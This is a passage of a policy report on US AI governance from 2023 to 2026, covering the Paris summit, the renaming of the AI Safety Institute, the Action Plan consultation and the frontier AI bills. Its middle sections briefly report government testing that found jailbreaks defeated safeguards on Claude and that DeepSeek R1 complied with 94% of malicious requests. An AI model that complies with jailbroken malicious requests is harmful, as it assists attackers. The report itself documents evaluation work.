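Vance had evidence for this. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, a requirement that OpenAI could meet far more easily than a start-up could. The GDPR, which Vance cited, also offers some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% just after the law took effect, and that the market became about 17% more concentrated.

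But when binding rules on advanced AI came close to passing, the large firms mostly fought them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Its best-known supporters included scientists with no market share to protect, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on how companies influence AI regulation. The experts worried mainly that industry pressure would produce weak rules or none, nearly the opposite of Vance's fear.

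Whether a safety rule protects incumbents depends on how it is written. A licence that every developer must obtain does protect them, but a duty that begins at a very high level of computing power or cost, as the reporting duty in EO 14110 did, falls on the incumbents themselves. Vance's question is worth asking about any particular proposal, but it fails as an argument against safety rules in general, because a rule can be worth having even if a company asks for it out of self-interest.

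### The statement that two governments did not sign

The summit ended with a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 signatories, including France, India, China and the European Union, endorsed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Washington gave no formal reason. Vance's speech suggests one, since he had asked for international regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", but a preference for light rules does not by itself explain rejecting a non-binding text. If that was the reason, the two governments had very different objections, as Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less governance. Three days after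 staying out, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Business groups and free-market researchers liked the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of Europe's "risk-averse" regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without asking first. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended Europe's approach at the same summit, saying that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted far more urgency about the risks, given how fast the technology was moving. He was criticising the whole summit, which had moved away from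 safety before Vance arrived.

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute's staff, the American officials who knew most about testing advanced models, were not in Paris. Reuters had reported shortly beforehand that the delegation would include staff from OSTP but nobody from the institute.

The Commerce Department had set up the institute within NIST after Biden signed EO 14110. The institute had no power to demand access to a model, but in August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before or around their public release. The testers looked for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On a set of public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best model they compared it with. They also tried publicly known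 jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) on Claude, and most of them worked.

The AI Safety Institute stayed open after EO 14110 was revoked because the Commerce Department had created it under its own authority, but no statute protected it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Later that month, several news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, which would have gutted the institute, then barely a year old. NIST eventually dismissed about 70 people across the whole agency.

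In March the institute revised the research agreement for members of its consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. WIRED obtained the new version and described it in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025). The institute had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with work on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", wording that closely follows EO 14179. This was a loss for researchers on discrimination, whose work the old agreement had invited.

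On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks he gave CAISI concerned national security. It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, still by voluntary agreement, and serve as industry's main contact in government. It would also assess foreign models and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

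CAISI soon returned to DeepSeek as part of its assessment of foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that an updated R1 had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and in May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The unit that many had expected to disappear in February 2025 ended up testing models from more American developers than it had under Biden. It no longer worked on fairness or had "safety" in its name, and it still depended on companies' consent.

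### Trump's words on AI risk in autumn 2026

The administration's position on international AI rules barely changed in the year after Paris. Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", although this time it did endorse the closing declaration, which was again non-binding.

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). But that same month, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, his administration announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). On 4 October he created an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington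 Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

By late November 2026, Trump had dropped his claim that the danger from AI was imaginary, but he still objected to strict rules. Early that month he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). That condition was consistent with Vance's speech. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

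He met Xi again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither government had put that agreement in a written statement.

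## The consultation on the AI Action Plan and what came of it

EO 14179 gave Trump's advisers until July 2025 to write an AI Action Plan. On 6 February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited the public, on behalf of the White House's OSTP, to comment on what the plan should include. NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, collected the comments. Each person or organisation could send one submission of up to 15 pages by 15 March.

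The notice listed about 20 topics, including chips, energy, open-source models, privacy, intellectual property, risks, regulation and export controls. In it, the new administration also said that EO 14110 had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI" through burdensome requirements. This criticism describes what the industry feared better than it describes the order's reporting duty, which was narrow.

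OSTP promised to take comments "into consideration", but it did not have to explain which ones it accepted or why, because the plan was not a regulation.

### Who answered

The White House published the comments in April. The office counted 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant messages, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* page. Individuals sent 9,313 and organisations sent the other 755.

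About 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many were worried about artists, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP found that around 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and that more than 90% of their comments were very short, negative and without a policy proposal. These people chose to write, so their comments show strong feeling among those who cared about copyright but are weak evidence of what Americans in general wanted.

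### Two readings of the comments

IFP used AI to pick out policy recommendations from the submissions. It concentrated on 721 from organisations, which it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations, or between six and seven from each. It then sorted them into 20 topics. The most popular were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP gave counts for eight topics that matched its own interests:

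| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

One recommendation could fall under several topics, so the counts overlap. They also do not show what position commenters took. The 194 recommendations on export controls include calls both to close loopholes and to speed up licences for trusted buyers, although IFP found that most were for stronger or more effective controls. The method also gives more weight to organisations that made many proposals than to those that made only one.

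IFP gave no error rate for the extraction, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough guide to what it might be. The researchers used a language model to find citations in comments on federal AI policy and checked the results against documents they had marked by hand. About 18% of the citing sentences the model picked out were wrong, and it missed about 10% of the real ones. IFP's totals are best read as approximate, because identifying where a recommendation begins and ends is harder than spotting a citation.

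The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, separately studied all 755 comments from organisations and described trends instead of counting proposals. Commenters often asked for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. They were split on regulation, but many who mainly wanted faster development still accepted some need for safeguards. A significant number praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

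The IAPP's account shows more clearly what organisations wanted, but words such as "many" and "numerous" are hard to check. The association had also filed its own comment. The two studies agree where they overlap. Both found strong interest in infrastructure and skills, and both found that commenters looked to NIST, the office named most often in IFP's recommendations.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

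The three developers all wanted faster permits for power and data centres, and quicker government purchases of AI. Anthropic (2025) proposed building 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. OpenAI (2025) wanted the government to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. Title I is a stronger part of the law than the one Biden's reporting duty had relied on.

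They differed more on state laws. OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones, in exchange for voluntarily sharing information with the federal government. It pointed to 781 AI bills in the states that year, though the IAPP noted in March that not all such bills would bind private companies. Its example of a state rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s … Request for Information* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption for frontier models without offering anything in return. Anthropic did not mention the subject.

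Anthropic also said nothing about copyright, while Google and OpenAI wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work under "fair use", the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Google argued that this did not significantly harm rights holders and avoided long, unpredictable negotiations. OpenAI cited national security, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not.

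Creative workers disagreed. The IAPP reported that members of Hollywood wrote in an open letter to the White House that there was "no reason to weaken or eliminate" copyright protections, and that AI companies could afford to pay for licences. This is a good reply to OpenAI, which treats losing fair use as losing the data altogether. Licensing would raise costs and might leave out works whose owners refused or could not be found, but American companies would still have data to train on.

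On export controls, the three companies wanted different things from the AI Diffusion Rule, which was then still due to take full effect in May. OpenAI would have kept its three groups of countries but moved many more into the top one and abolished the national limits on chips. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, of which it is one. Anthropic wanted tighter controls:

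- The government should restrict Nvidia's H20, then still on sale in China.
- It should lower the 1,700-chip level below which buyers in most countries needed no licence.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

All three companies wanted the government to be able to test advanced models, particularly for their ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted testing to be "purely voluntary", perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute that would give companies a single "front door" to the government. Google also favoured voluntary tests. It suggested that a developer's home government do the testing and other countries accept the results, so companies would not have to repeat tests in every market.

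Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. It alone of the three supported compulsory testing, provided that evidence showed AI posed critical risks to national security. It said its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted Congress to pass laws covering the large models that could threaten national security. It described most other systems, especially the smaller ones that start-ups and academics build, as "relatively benign", according to the IAPP.

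### The plan of July 2025

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The 28-page document had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. Like other OSTP reports, the plan was advisory and had no legal force.

| What commenters had asked for | What the plan proposed |
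|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | New exemptions from environmental review, and federal land for building |
| AI education and retraining | More training funds and a centre to study AI's effects on jobs |
| Government testing of models | National security assessments, shared testing methods and studies of Chinese models |
| Preemption of state laws | Less federal money for some states with burdensome AI rules, but no preemption |
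| Clearer copyright rules, in either direction | Nothing |
| A federal privacy law | Nothing |
| Rules for high-risk uses | No new rules, though NIST would do more work on standards |

The plan also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and stated that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. Trump did mention copyright in his speech launching the plan, saying that enforcement should not hold back innovation. OpenAI and Google had made a similar argument.

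The plan's campaign against "woke AI" did not originate in the consultation, since the IAPP found that only a few organisations had made it a priority. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its Risk Management Framework, which many commenters had praised. It also directed agencies to buy large language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias".

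Trump signed three orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan. Unlike the plan, they bound federal agencies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* made the plan's purchasing advice mandatory for agencies, but set no rule for models that companies sell to anyone else. The order on data-centre permits revoked Biden's EO 14141. The third set up a programme to help American companies export chips, models and software as a package.

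### Did the comments shape the plan?

After the plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. Their content does match, but this does not show that the submission caused them. Some of the agreement probably came from companies asking for what the White House already wanted. Trump had declared an energy emergency and promised faster permits before the consultation opened, and the companies wrote their comments with this in mind. OpenAI began with a quotation from EO 14179, Google quoted Vance's speech in Paris, and Anthropic praised Trump's first-day energy measures.

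An unusual request that later appears in policy is better evidence of influence. The best example is OpenAI's proposal for a "front door". Three months later, CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, took on that role and the job of assessing foreign models, which OpenAI had also suggested. Anthropic had asked for channels to share warnings about threats, modelled on centres that already serve critical industries, and the plan proposed such a centre for AI. But both companies had other ways to reach officials, and other people could have had the same ideas.

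Timing can mislead as well. The administration blocked the H20 a month after Anthropic had asked for this, but reversed the decision that summer.

Research on ordinary regulations gives mixed results, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. Some studies find that businesses influence final rules more than others do. Studies of large collections of comments find at best a weak link between what people ask for and what the rules contain. An analysis of 854 federal rules found that agencies had left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Those citations give researchers a record to study, but OSTP did not have to leave one. The clearest lesson is that nearly 9,000 individual comments on copyright were not enough to get the subject into the plan.

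### The order against state AI laws

Preemption remained unsettled after the plan. Republicans in Congress had tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. His order, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, used several kinds of pressure:

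- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on grants.
- **Federal regulators.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
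- **A bill.** Sacks and Kratsios would draft a law for Congress to preempt state AI rules. It would leave alone state laws on child safety, most of those on data-centre infrastructure, and those on states' own use of AI.

The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. It repeated the common mistake of crediting EO 14179 with revoking Biden's order.

Trump's main argument was that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups. This is a reasonable worry about laws that affect many ordinary businesses, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the order singled out. The argument is weaker for laws on frontier models, which few companies can afford to build. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as having the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks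 and incident reporting. Their details may still conflict, but a company able to train a frontier model can probably manage three similar sets of rules.

### The frontier AI bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill on AI. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in return bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI had proposed a similar trade in March 2025, but the bill would make the companies' side compulsory. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

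On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

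Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The criticism was awkward for Anthropic, which had gone further than any other company on testing in the 2025 consultation.

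By early December there were three main proposals in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed this version.
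- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.

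The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force had just given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a much stricter approach than the 2025 plan's.

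None of the three proposals is law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote. But Trump still opposed strict rules in November and could veto any bill that passes.
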